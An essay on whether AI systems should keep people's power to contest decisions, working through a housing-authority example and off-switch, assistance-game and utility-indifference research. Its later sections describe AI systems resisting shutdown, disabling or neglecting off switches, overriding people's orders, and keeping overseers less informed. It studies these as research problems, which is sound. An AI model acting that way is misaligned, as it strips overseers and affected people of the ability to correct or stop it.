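# Whether AI systems should preserve human contestation even when they can predict and accommodate it

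## The question, its terms and a running example

Contestation means challenging a decision that affects you and demanding an answer, a review or a change. Tenants appeal against benefit refusals, users dispute the removal of their posts, and prisoners ask parole boards to hear them in person. Traditionally, decision-makers have learned of an objection only when somebody made it. But an AI system trained on records of past choices can forecast who would object to a decision, and an organisation that trusts the forecast can change the decision before anyone speaks. The question is whether people should still have the power to object once that happens, or whether objections matter only as information about what people want.

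Suppose a housing authority has 1,000 tenants claiming rent support and uses an AI system to decide every claim. Before the letters go out, the system forecasts which tenants would object to their decisions and changes those decisions to suit them. One tenant lost half her shifts in March. The system first used her old wages and refused her claim. It then forecast that she would probably object, recalculated using her new wages and approved the payment. She receives a letter granting support and never learns of the refusal. After a year, the appeals office, where a panel of three people hears disputed claims, has few cases left, and the authority's managers propose to close it. They argue that the office exists to correct wrong decisions, that decisions are now right when tenants receive them, and that the money spent on salaries could go towards rent support.

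### The terms, applied to the authority

If the tenant had received the refusal and written back to dispute the wage figure, that would have been contestation in its most familiar form. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of public submissions on Australia's AI ethics framework, found that a majority treated contesting as something that happens after a decision, such as an appeal. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) reports the same tendency in technical research, and quotes the European data protection rule that gives people a right "to contest the decision". Contesting in this sense requires that someone has received a decision and dislikes it. The authority's system acts earlier. The refusal disappears before it is posted, so a right built around appeals cannot apply to it.

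*Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), a design study, draws on a wider definition, in which contestable AI stays open to human intervention throughout its lifecycle and sets up a "procedural relationship" between the people whom decisions affect and the people who control the system. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) found that, beyond single decisions, people also challenge the purposes that AI systems serve and the way institutions buy and supervise them. For example, a tenant may think that the authority should not count a lodger's rent as income, or should not use AI for rent support at all. Forecasts about 1,000 separate letters do not cover either complaint.

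Accommodation means changing a decision to suit an objection, whether someone made the objection or a system only predicted it. The panel accommodates a tenant when it upholds her appeal, and the system accommodated the tenant with the lost shifts when it silently recalculated her claim. She ends up with the same amount of money in both cases. The system acted on a predicted objection, which is its estimate that she would object if someone told her of the decision and she were able to respond. That condition strengthens the case for accommodation because it includes tenants who could not have read the appeal form or would have feared annoying their landlord.

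Such forecasts come from preference learning, which means inferring what people want from their choices, ratings, words or corrections so that a system can act on it. The authority's system might learn from ten years of appeal files. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes the main method of aligning advanced AI as training large statistical models to predict human choice data. It identifies a basic weakness in this method, which is that the options people choose between may differ in thousands of respects at once, so a choice rarely reveals which respect mattered. If a tenant abandoned an appeal last year, nobody can tell from the file whether she came to agree with the decision or ran out of patience.

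Corrigibility concerns a different relationship, the one between an AI system and the people entitled to correct it or shut it down. A corrigible system does not resist them. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, describes corrigible goals as ones that allow changes "requested through designated channels". *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a stricter definition, under which the system shuts down when asked, has no incentive to prevent the shutdown, and does not press its own off button. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes corrigible agents, which defer to those with legitimate authority over them, from submissive ones, which follow any instruction, including a malicious one. At the housing authority, the people with that authority are the managers and their engineers. They can switch the system off without any interference from it, but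 no tenant can. An AI system can therefore be fully corrigible while the people it decides about have no way to contest anything.

A procedural right to object entitles tenants to challenge a decision and get an answer, whether or not the challenge improves the outcome. A tenant with this right could insist on a hearing about her wages even if everyone at the authority knew the panel would confirm the figure.

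### What an objection can do

"Objecting" covers three separate powers, and a good forecast can replace only some of them. When the tenant writes that her hours fell in March, she gives the authority information. If her letter does nothing else, a reliable forecast makes it redundant.

She may also be demanding an answer, in which case the authority owes her a reply that addresses her reasons. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls contestation "a credible second look" and lists its requirements: plain notice that people may challenge a decision and how to do so, short published deadlines, impartial reconsideration, and an explanation and remedy that make sense in publicly declared terms. The tenant with the lost shifts got the right payment but none of these. Nobody told her which wage figure the authority had first used, so she cannot guard against the same mistake next year.

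Finally, she may be able to stop or reverse the decision, through a panel whose ruling binds the authority. Getting an answer does not give her this power. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* contrasts contestable systems with merely explainable ones, which typically carry no requirement to correct the AI when an explanation exposes a fault. Forecasting objections does not give her the power either, because whoever runs the system still decides what to do about them. The managers could decide to accommodate only those objections that cost less than £50 a month, and without a panel the tenants could not stop them.

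### The committee that need not meet

A sharper version of the managers' reasoning comes from an argument among AI safety researchers. At Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied how to combine human and AI judgement when checking the output of AI systems. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, they reported that combining human and AI ratings on a fact-checking task worked better than relying on either alone. In a forum post about the work, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argued that people would have to keep giving input, particularly about values. They wrote that human values keep evolving and that humans are "definitionally more accurate" than AI about those values. They thought an AI system was unlikely to be able to work out what people want in completely new situations without consulting them.

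A commenter named Charlie disagreed. Charlie argued that people give different answers in different contexts and sometimes disown an answer when asked about it, so their responses need interpretation and cannot be treated as accurate by definition. Charlie also said that AI would become smart enough to predict human behaviour in new contexts, so nobody could rely on its ignorance of human behaviour to keep it corrigible.

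Sophie Bridgers replied for the team in the comments on *Human-AI Complementarity* that "definitionally accurate" meant that something is a human value only if humans actually hold it, even if they express it badly. An action that no human would endorse, even under the best conditions, cannot be in line with human values. She sketched how people might write a constitution, or set of principles, for an AI to follow. Carefully chosen people deliberate over a series of questions, the AI drafts a constitution from their answers, and the people review the draft. Their disagreements reveal values that the AI missed, and the AI can challenge criticisms that contradict their earlier answers. She maintained that humans would have to stay in the loop to determine whether the result was reasonable.

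Charlie's reply is the substitution argument, which holds that a committee reviewing an AI's proposal is "a physical system that can be predicted". An AI that is good enough at prediction can compute what this committee would conclude about this proposal at this time, and treat the result as feedback. If the prediction is accurate, the committee does not need to meet. Charlie added that meeting might even do harm, because the AI could manipulate a real committee more easily than a calculation inside itself.

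The same argument can be applied to the appeals panel instead of the committee. The panel's ruling depends on its members and the file in front of them. If a model reaches the same ruling as the panel on every file, the authority can apply the model's rulings and each tenant will get the money the panel would have awarded. The model has to do more than predict objections, since a tenant may object and deserve to lose. The conclusion follows if holding a panel hearing has no value beyond the ruling. The argument depends mostly on that assumption, and Charlie did not argue for it.

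Bridgers instead questioned the accuracy of the prediction, asking how anyone would know that the AI had learned people's values and was predicting correctly. Testing this requires some human input, and the testing has to continue because values change and systems drift. The housing authority's staff propose to close the appeals office because of the forecasts, but that office is one of the few places where they would discover that the forecasts had gone wrong. Bridgers also observed that a system able to predict people perfectly might still learn to deceive them, or behave differently in use than it did in training.

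She then conceded that if evaluation showed the AI was accurate, further human input "could be more limited", though some monitoring would probably still be needed. She explained that the team's argument was more about training, evaluation and monitoring than about real-time decisions. On these terms, human review is quality control, and the need for it shrinks as measured accuracy rises. An authority whose model's measured accuracy was high enough could have its panel hear only an occasional sample of cases, and the tenants in the sample would be there to test the model. The appeal to changing values is also weaker than it looks, because Charlie's prediction already takes time as an input, and a good enough model of the panel would also predict how next year's panel would decide.

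Neither side discussed people in the tenants' position. A review committee checks an AI on everyone's behalf, but a tenant objects to what an authority is doing to her.

### The two positions and what divides them

Defenders of accommodation hold that tenants want their rent paid correctly and on time, and that appealing is a slow and tiring way to achieve this. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) states the general thesis behind this view: an AI system aligned to one person should act to maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences, and a system aligned to many people should do the same for their aggregated preferences. A forecast also covers all 1,000 tenants, not only those who appeal, so to defenders a half-empty appeals office looks like a waste of money. Even *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024), which is sceptical of replacing voters with AI proxies, grants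 that politicians often represent their electors badly and that proxies that worked well could represent them more faithfully, with less effort from citizens.

Defenders of a procedural right reply that good treatment at someone else's discretion is not enough. Nossel, who sits on the board that reviews Meta's content decisions, makes this argument against Anthropic in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 asks Claude not to undermine human oversight even when it is confident in its own reasoning. Nossel objects that the document directs the model but guarantees nothing to users. They learn that Claude will mean well, but they get no right to notice or reasons and no way to contest a harmful output. She argues that the framers of the US Constitution added a bill of rights because they expected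 even a well-intended government to overreach.

Election law scholars have the same dispute. *Alignment, Autonomy, and Democratic Consent* (Eisler, 2025) criticizes the legal scholar Nicholas Stephanopoulos's view that election law should align what government does with what the people prefer. Eisler finds the goal attractive but thinks it neglects consent. A government could match popular preferences while suppressing speech, and a polity whose members are equal, but not by their own volition, is what Eisler calls an "egalitarian autocracy". The 1,000 tenants could be living under a small egalitarian autocracy, even though they are treated alike and rather well.

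Which position is right depends partly on how much objections improve accuracy. If the forecasts capture everything that tenants would have told the panel, closing the office loses no accuracy. Whether they do depends on how many objectors the forecasts miss and on how much a system can learn by waiting for a human response, which the off-switch game models mathematically. The drop in appeals does little to settle the question. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) warns that people who see a system predict successfully may assume it has already weighed their reasons, and a tenant who assumes this has no reason to write in. A survey showing that tenants are satisfied wouldn't settle it either. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a test based only on satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish systems that respect people's agency from systems that win compliance by shaping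 what people want.

Another issue is control, meaning who can make the authority change course against its will. Managers who can perfectly predict every objection are still free to ignore those objections, and on Philip Pettit's theory of domination, this freedom wrongs the tenants even if the managers never use it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) raises the same issue by asking why a highly sophisticated AI reading of the public's wishes should not replace voting. It accepts that such readings can help the public understand itself, but argues that making them binding would be "profoundly disempowering", partly because citizens could not verify that the system had treated them equally or hold it to account.

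The last question is about the tenant's standing, meaning what the authority owes her as the person whose rent is at issue, even if a hearing would change nothing. An eighteenth-century English judge, Fortescue, recalled hearing that even God did not sentence Adam before calling on him to make his defence. An all-knowing judge learns nothing from a hearing, so if Adam was owed one, it was for some other reason. English courts are still working out how far this principle extends. In *R (on the application of Brockie) v Parole Board* (2025), the judge faced two readings of an earlier Supreme Court ruling on prisoners' hearings: that the second decision-maker must not simply review the first decision, or that a "results-led approach" is forbidden. The managers' case for closing the appeals office is entirely results-led, and it succeeds only if the tenants have no claim to a hearing that wouldn't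 change the outcome.

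## Objection as evidence of what people want

If an objection matters only as information, it should be possible to calculate its value. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a paper on how to keep machines from resisting shutdown, gives a formula for this. A robot whose job is to fetch coffee cannot fetch it once it is switched off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch. The paper proposes robots that aim at a person's good but are uncertain what that good is. If the person reaches for the switch, such a robot has evidence that it was about to harm her, and it serves her better by letting her press it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) points out that the model fits any system that can either decide alone or hand the decision to a person. The housing authority's system has that choice whenever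 it can consult a tenant.

### The moves and the payoffs

Suppose the system has data suggesting that a tenant's wages fell, and it could recalculate her claim. She gains if the new wage figure is right, but if it is wrong, she will have to repay the excess later, which is worse for her than no change. Let U be the value of the recalculation to her, positive for a gain and negative for a loss. She knows U, but the system has only a probability for each value U might take. The system's sole aim is to do well by her.

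The system moves first and has three options. It can make the change without asking the tenant, propose the change and wait for her reply, or do nothing, which in the original game means the robot switches itself off. The tenant gets a move only if the system waits, and then she either stops the change or allows it.

| System's move | Tenant would stop the change | Tenant would let it through |
|---|---|---|
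| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The tenant's behaviour enters the formula as π(U), the probability that she lets the change through when it is worth U to her. Waiting is therefore worth E[π(U)U], where E stands for the average over all the values U might take, weighted by the system's probabilities. A system that decides alone will pick the better of acting, worth E[U] on average, and doing nothing, worth 0. The incentive to defer is the difference:

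Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

The system does better by waiting for the tenant when Δ is positive and by deciding without her when Δ is negative.

### A tenant who never makes mistakes

Suppose the recalculation is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the system waits, and the tenant always knows her own interest, she allows the recalculation when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Δ is therefore 9 − 7 = 2, which equals the expected harm she prevents, 0.1 × 20.

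Theorem 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues generalises this. If the person is perfectly rational, approving whenever U is zero or more and refusing otherwise, Δ is never negative. It is strictly positive whenever the system assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes. Δ equals the smaller of the expected gain from the good outcomes (9 in the example) and the expected loss from the bad ones (2). The theorem holds even for a highly confident system, because asking has no drawback and the person always answers correctly. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) derives a similar result for a system that also faces an adversary, namely that any uncertainty about the payoffs is a reason to ask when the human is rational.

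But the incentive may be tiny. Suppose better forecasting raises the probability that the change is good from 0.9 to 0.99. Acting at once is then worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9, so Δ falls to 0.2. At 0.999 it is 0.02. At certainty it is zero, because the system assigns no probability to any harm the tenant could prevent.

In the original game, asking has no drawback, but a real authority has to write to the tenant and hold up her payment while she answers. If the letter and the delay subtract 0.5 on the same scale, asking still gains 1.5 when the system is 90% sure, breaks even at 97.5%, and loses 0.3 at 99%. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, proved that if communication carries any penalty, a system with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person. They advise people who want to keep their off switch not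 to penalise messages to the machine. An authority that makes tenants harder to consult, through long forms or a slow helpline, gives its system a reason not to consult them.

So a theorem supports the managers who want to close the appeals office. In this model, an objection has value only while it is informative, and a system that can already predict the objection learns less from hearing it.

### When the tenant can be wrong

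People sometimes refuse things that would have helped them. Corollary 1 of the original paper covers a system that is certain of U. For that system, waiting is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational. If the recalculation is certain to be worth 10 and the tenant turns down one good change in ten, waiting loses 1 on average and gains nothing.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They say it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. The car's task is clear, and a toddler could hardly tell whether the car was driving badly, let alone respond sensibly. They say the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because it depends on the passenger's reasoning.

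Most adults fall between the toddler and the perfect judge. Suppose the tenant stops one good change in ten and lets through one bad change in ten. When the system is 90% sure, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 20 = 7.9, which still beats acting alone. When the system is 99% sure, acting alone is better.

| Probability that the change is good | Value of acting at once | Δ, tenant never errs | Δ, tenant errs 10% of the time |
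|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0.2 | −0.81 |

Better forecasts push Δ towards zero. It never falls below zero if the tenant is perfect, but it does if she is fallible, and in this example that happens when the system is about 95% sure. Her judgement is no worse than before, but the system's forecasts have improved, so her mistakes now do more harm than her corrections prevent. The system therefore acts without asking her, even if asking takes no time or effort.

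A fixed error rate is crude, because people err more often when little is at stake. The original paper therefore also models a "noisily rational" person, who lets an action through with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

Here β measures how unreliable she is. At β = 0 she is perfectly rational, and as β grows her choices approach coin flips. With β = 5 she would approve a change worth 10 about 88% of the time and a change worth 1 only 55% of the time. If the system's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

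Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

The term π′(U) is the rate at which her approval rises as the action gets better for her, so it measures how closely her decisions follow her interests. C is the event that she overrides the system's best guess. The subtracted part is the value those overrides would lose if they were random, like lightning striking the power supply. Her responsiveness multiplied by the system's uncertainty, σ², offsets that loss. As σ² shrinks to zero, the offset disappears, however sensible she is, and only the loss from overrides remains.

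Wängberg and colleagues dropped the bell curve and the particular error formula, and showed that for any belief and any pattern of mistakes, the best move depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the person's probability of choosing correctly in each of those two cases. Benavoli and colleagues object that this unrealistically treats a fallible human as someone who sometimes tries to minimise her own utility. But with only two options, picking the worse one by mistake has the same result as picking it on purpose, so the calculation still holds.

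The difference between the two kinds of error matters for complaint systems. Suppose a tenant objects to every bad change but also to some good ones. When the system is 90% sure that a change is good, consulting her improves the expected outcome as long as she rejects fewer than 22% of good changes. When it is 99% sure, that limit falls to 2%. Failing to object to a bad change does much less harm, because it leaves a tenant where she would have been if the system had acted alone. A highly confident system can therefore tolerate tenants who stay silent far more easily than tenants who complain too much.

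### Listening without deferring

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, distinguishes what a person wants from what she says she wants, which the original game treats as the same. In his example, Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob's estimate of what the booking is worth to her is spread evenly between −10 and 90, so Rob is 90% sure that she would like it. Booking outright is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5. But her answer might mislead, because Rob mishears it or because she is fooling herself. If the chance of that exceeds about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking.

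Rob would still lose nothing by hearing her answer. At a 2% chance of being misled, deferring to Alice is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing her answer and then choosing freely is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Deferring can lower it because Rob gives up the option of going ahead after hearing "no".

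The value of the information tenants provide can justify consulting them, but not giving them a veto.

Neth also doubts that the guarantee of listening will hold for real systems. Agents that give extra weight to worst cases may rationally avoid information because it might mislead them. Exact updating is also computationally intractable, so a sensible machine would allow for its own mistakes, and Good's theorem does not cover such a machine. The objection most relevant to the tenants concerns the system's prior, the probabilities it starts from. The game appealed to researchers because nobody can write down a correct list of human preferences, and an uncertain robot that always defers would not need one. If answers can mislead, whether the robot defers depends on its prior, and a correct prior is presumably just as hard to write down. The 0.99 in the worked example is the system's own confidence,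 so a system that was 99% sure but right only 80% of the time would skip the question just as readily.

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, make the related point that human operators should not always accept a machine's refusal to follow an order, because autonomous machines are sometimes wrong too. The off-switch game has no move for rejecting a refusal, and the tenant cannot reply once the system has acted.

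### Facts that only one side knows

According to a footnote in the original paper, a robot with perfect knowledge of someone's preferences may still need an off switch. The person may know a fact about the world that the robot lacks, and so may see that its plan is disastrous. For example, a housing system could have an exact estimate of how much a tenant values prompt payment but no record that her bank closed her account on Monday.

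Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, built a model of this situation in which each side sees only part of the truth. In their main example a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the deletion code it has obtained is of the older "legacy" type or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

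| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which yields 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. Running bad legacy code loses only 1, whereas always asking leads her to refuse legacy code that would have worked. The best assistant therefore sometimes goes ahead without asking her, even though she is perfectly rational and both sides want the same outcome.

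Garber and colleagues' result on redundant observations bears most directly on predicted objections. The human's observations are redundant if they add no information about the state of the world beyond what the AI has observed. In that case there is an optimal policy under which the AI never defers, and if the AI's observations are the redundant ones, there is an optimal policy under which it always defers. Replacing appeals with forecasts assumes that tenants' observations are redundant, and the closed bank account shows how that assumption can fail. It also shows that the protection is narrow, because if the bank reports closures to the authority automatically, the tenant's knowledge becomes redundant and this reason for consulting her disappears.

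The AI also never needs to defer if the human can tell it everything she has observed, because it then knows everything she knows. Within the model, a tenant who has given all her evidence has no further claim to make the decision herself.

Garber and colleagues show that an AI can defer less to a person who is better informed. In a variant of the file example, when the human sees only whether her system is some version of 1 or some version of 2, the assistant asks about both kinds of code. When she sees the full version number, it asks about only one kind and runs the other without consulting her. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33 because her more precise knowledge allows a better division of labour. They also consider a person who infers nothing from the assistant's decision to ask. In that case, giving her more information can lower the payoff, so the AI could have an incentive to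 keep her less informed. An authority that withholds the wage figure from its decision letters might be acting on the same incentive.

These results assume a single round, a rational human and no penalty for asking questions. Garber and colleagues caution that the payoffs may not capture everything people care about, so a policy that avoids shutdown can be optimal in the model and still be worrying.

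### When the system's model of people is wrong

The calculations so far assume that the system's model of human preferences is roughly right. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) tests what happens when it isn't. In the paper's model, a robot learns what a person wants from a series of her orders, and can either follow the latest order or do what it estimates she would prefer. The paper proves that if she is not perfectly rational, the best possible robot sometimes disobeys and serves her better than one that always obeys. In simulations with ten options, each described by ten features, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were optimal anyway. The less rational the person was, the more the robot eventually gained by ignoring her mistakes, though it also took longer to learn from her.

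They then removed some of the features the person cared about from the robot's model. The robot became less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. An example in their proofs suggests why. Suppose a system offers a tenant three payments, and the larger ones also arrive sooner. She chooses the middle one because the largest would make her son lose his free school meals. The system represents payments only by size and speed, and no weighting of those two features makes the middle payment the best choice. Because its model leaves out her reason, the system can only treat her choice as a mistake, and it overrides her.

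Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient than necessary, but it still outperformed a blindly obedient one in the end. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend using models with too many features rather than too few, and starting with a trial period. During the trial, the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether its model would have led it to obey them anyway. If it would often have disobeyed, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. The researchers conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders but should "err on the side of obedience" in the meantime. Likewise, if a surprising number of appeals seem foolish, the housing authority has reason to distrust its forecasting model before it distrusts the tenants.

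Whether a system defers also depends on how it represents its uncertainty. In the signalling paper, Benavoli and colleagues had a simulated human send a robot thirty noisy choices, which the robot used to estimate her preferences and decide whether to defer. Over 1,000 runs, a robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred, while robots that also tracked how wrong the estimate might be sometimes did. Standard neural networks produce single best estimates, so a forecasting system built on such a network can fail to defer even if nobody chose to design it that way.

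Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon describe another way of misreading people in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025). People sometimes find two options incomparable, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good. A tenant might feel this way about a flat near her mother and a cheaper one near her work. Common methods of training AI on human feedback force her to choose. If asked twice, she may give different answers, and the system will record her as irrational. The system has less incentive to defer to people who seem irrational, so it will then consult her less on the questions she finds hardest. The researchers propose letting people answer that they cannot rank the options.

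### Objecting by invitation

In every version of the game, the machine decides whether the human gets a say. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the idea to many steps and makes this explicit. At each step, the AI chooses to act or to ask while the human chooses to trust or to oversee, and the human's oversight takes effect only if the AI has asked. The human cannot, by design, override the AI when it acts alone, so safety depends on the AI submitting to oversight voluntarily. By contrast, a tenant who contests a decision by writing to the appeals panel starts the process herself, often because nobody thought they needed to ask about her case.

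The game also assumes that the system's only aim is her good. The formula for Δ includes only her gains and losses, so it cannot predict how an authority with its own budget will respond to an objection that costs it money.

Even a benevolent system's incentive to defer to people is fragile. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note an important limitation of their model, which is that the human at the switch is the only source of information about what she wants. With other sources, a robot might disable its switch, learn from them, and then decide for itself. Ten years of appeal files are such a source. AI safety researchers call the general difficulty the problem of fully updated deference, meaning that a system that has learned all it can from people has no informational reason left to defer to them. Artificially inflating the system's uncertainty is a poor fix. In the original paper's simulations,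 this strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss grew with the number of options it had.

Two proposals from 2025 therefore give the system a reason, beyond its own uncertainty, to obey a stop order even when it has nothing to learn from one. Benavoli and colleagues would give lexical priority to shutdown instructions, so no amount of success at the task could outweigh them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* adds a small set of built-in goals to an adapted version of the game with private information, and uses them to guarantee corrigibility.

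## Deference that survives learning

The problem of fully updated deference may also arise earlier, while a system is still uncertain. If the system expects to run out of things to learn from people, it may already have a reason to resist correction.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raised this objection against Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, favours assistance games, in which an AI aims to maximise a person's utility function (a score for how good each outcome is for her) and has to infer that function from what she does. The Astral Codex Ten essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains MIRI's objection through an AI with three theories about what people want.

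### Three theories and six options

An AI thinks it equally likely that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer screams and lunges for the off switch, which is strong evidence that people don't want blue paperclips.

Suppose the best result anyone could achieve if they knew the truth is worth 1, and people who want staples get nothing from paperclips, and vice versa. The AI expects people to achieve 0.6 if it lets them take over, and it expects that finding out the truth would reduce the result by 0.05.

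| What the AI does next | Expected value, by the AI's own estimate |
|---|---|
| Keeps making blue paperclips | about 0 |
| Switches to red paperclips | 0.5 |
| Switches to yellow staples | 0.5 |
| Makes half of each | 0.5 |
| Lets the programmer switch it off | 0.6 |
| Stays on, finds out which theory is true, then acts on it | 0.95 |

The case for assistance games compares the first five rows. With two theories left, letting the programmer switch the AI off is best as long as people would achieve more than half of what is possible. A real AI would have far more than two theories, which lowers this threshold. With 1,000 equally likely theories, a guess is worth 0.001 of what is possible, and people need to do only slightly better than that.

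MIRI's objection is the sixth row. An AI that is unsure what the programmer wants, but expects to find out, has a reason to keep her away from the switch, because it can't find out if it is switched off. It doesn't help her if some doubts never clear up. Once the AI expects no further evidence, it weights the remaining theories by their probabilities and pursues the average, so it behaves like a system with one fixed goal.

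Making the AI believe that watching people will teach it nothing probably wouldn't preserve its deference. The AI yields only because it expects people to serve the true goal better than it would. If people's actions closely follow that goal, the AI can learn the goal by watching them. Their actions would reveal nothing if they suited every remaining theory of the goal equally well, but then a more capable AI could probably find actions that suit all the theories even better, and it would have no reason to yield.

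### Whether the refusal would be a mistake

Real people don't want the universe filled with office supplies, so all three theories are false. Ivan Vendrov, who considers the problem a weak objection to utility uncertainty, argues that the example is alarming for this reason. Any advocate of assistance games would agree that the AI must give some probability to the truth. Vendrov therefore assumes that one of the three theories is correct and asks whether the AI is right that a shutdown would be bad for people. If it is, switching it off would leave them worse off by their own standards. Otherwise, the AI has made a factual mistake, which more capable systems should do less often.

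Vendrov considers two ways a very capable AI could still be mistaken. Its code might contain an error, but that threatens almost every approach to alignment. More seriously, developers might select systems for getting things done and not for having true beliefs, which would put systems that reason carefully about uncertainty at a commercial disadvantage. Vendrov concludes that "fully updated deference" really consists of two other problems, a badly chosen prior and the competitive disadvantage of keeping beliefs accurate.

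Russell made a similar reply in an exchange with Yudkowsky that Astral Codex Ten published. He said MIRI's AI could be certain of something terrible only if someone gave it a prior that ruled out everything else. If the prior excluded the truth but included something 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of the best result, which is probably far more than they could manage alone. He also questioned the sixth row, because "keep observing" is itself an action that people may want to stop, for instance if the machine is blocking a railway line. Unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless, the AI has the usual reason to ask permission.

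Yudkowsky answered that the AI stops exploring when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also expected any learning rule people currently know how to write down to settle on goals far from human values. According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement is about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of people that no evidence would correct.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, responded to Vendrov by explaining why many researchers refuse to set the prior aside. Uncertainty about utility doesn't produce corrigibility once all the evidence is in, so somebody still has to write a learning procedure that reaches the right answer with unlimited data. Many researchers think that is very hard, and became interested in corrigibility because it might let them avoid the problem. Vendrov's argument assumes the problem is solved. Christiano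 thought there was still room for optimism if the limit of unlimited data is far away, or if the science of human decision-making keeps up with AI. He also doubted that realistic uncertainty about what people want would lead an AI to kill everyone, because people so obviously don't want that.

Christiano's point seems decisive about how well uncertainty can work as a safeguard. People want an off switch mainly in case the system has misunderstood them, so a switch that works only if the system's starting assumptions were sound gives them little protection. Suppose a tenant turned down a larger payment for the sake of free school meals, and the housing system has no way to represent those meals. Ten more years of appeal files will make the system more confident but won't correct its mistake.

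Vendrov's reply also defends only accommodation. Vendrov argues that where the system's assumptions are sound, overriding a tenant would be good for her by her own standards. This wouldn't give her any say, and Vendrov doesn't claim that it would.

Astral Codex Ten describes two ways to succeed at alignment that correspond closely to this choice. Developers could build a "sovereign" AI, so good that nobody would want to stop it, or a corrigible one that people can stop when it goes wrong. A sovereign AI treats commands only as evidence of what people want. If the best version of you wanted it reprogrammed, it would reprogram itself before you asked. The housing authority's system treats tenants the same way when it changes a decision to suit a predicted objection. Yudkowsky maintained that even a perfect learning rule would produce only a sovereign, which would still not let anyone switch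 it off.

### Paying the system to be indifferent

Deference that survives learning has to come from something other than doubt. The 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues, most of them at MIRI, lists the requirements for such a system. It should tolerate its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off, and preferably help them. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair its safety mechanisms when they break, or at least report the damage, and it must preserve the programmers' ability to make corrections even when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

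Soares and colleagues then tried to write a utility function for the simplest case, a single shutdown button. The system has one utility function for normal work, U_N, and another for shutting down, U_S. It doesn't work to switch from U_N to U_S when someone presses the button. If normal work is worth 100 to the system and shutting down is worth 0, it will try to prevent the press, and if shutting down is worth more, it will try to get someone to press the button.

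The approach known as utility indifference removes the difference with a top-up, θ:

- if nobody presses the button, the system receives U_N;
- if somebody presses it, the system receives U_S + θ, where θ is the expected value of U_N without a press minus the expected value of U_S with one.

In the example θ is 100, so the system expects 100 whether or not the button is pressed. It therefore gains nothing by blocking the button or causing a press. This holds however much the system knows, because the top-up doesn't depend on the system being uncertain about what people want.

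The formula has a loophole. Suppose a payment run is equally likely to go well, worth 100, or badly, worth 20, for an average of 60. The system could arrange for someone to press the button whenever the run goes badly. Only good runs would then go without a press, so their average would be 100, and the top-up would raise the runs with a press to 100 as well. The system would gain 40 on average without improving any payments. A repaired version calculates the top-up from what would have happened if nobody had pressed the button, whether the run was going well or badly.

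A deeper weakness of indifference is that it gives the system no reason to keep the shutdown button working. The system will leave a loose wire unrepaired if mending it would lower its score by 1, and it will omit the shutdown code from a helper program if including the code would lower its score by the same amount. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal they knew of met all their requirements.

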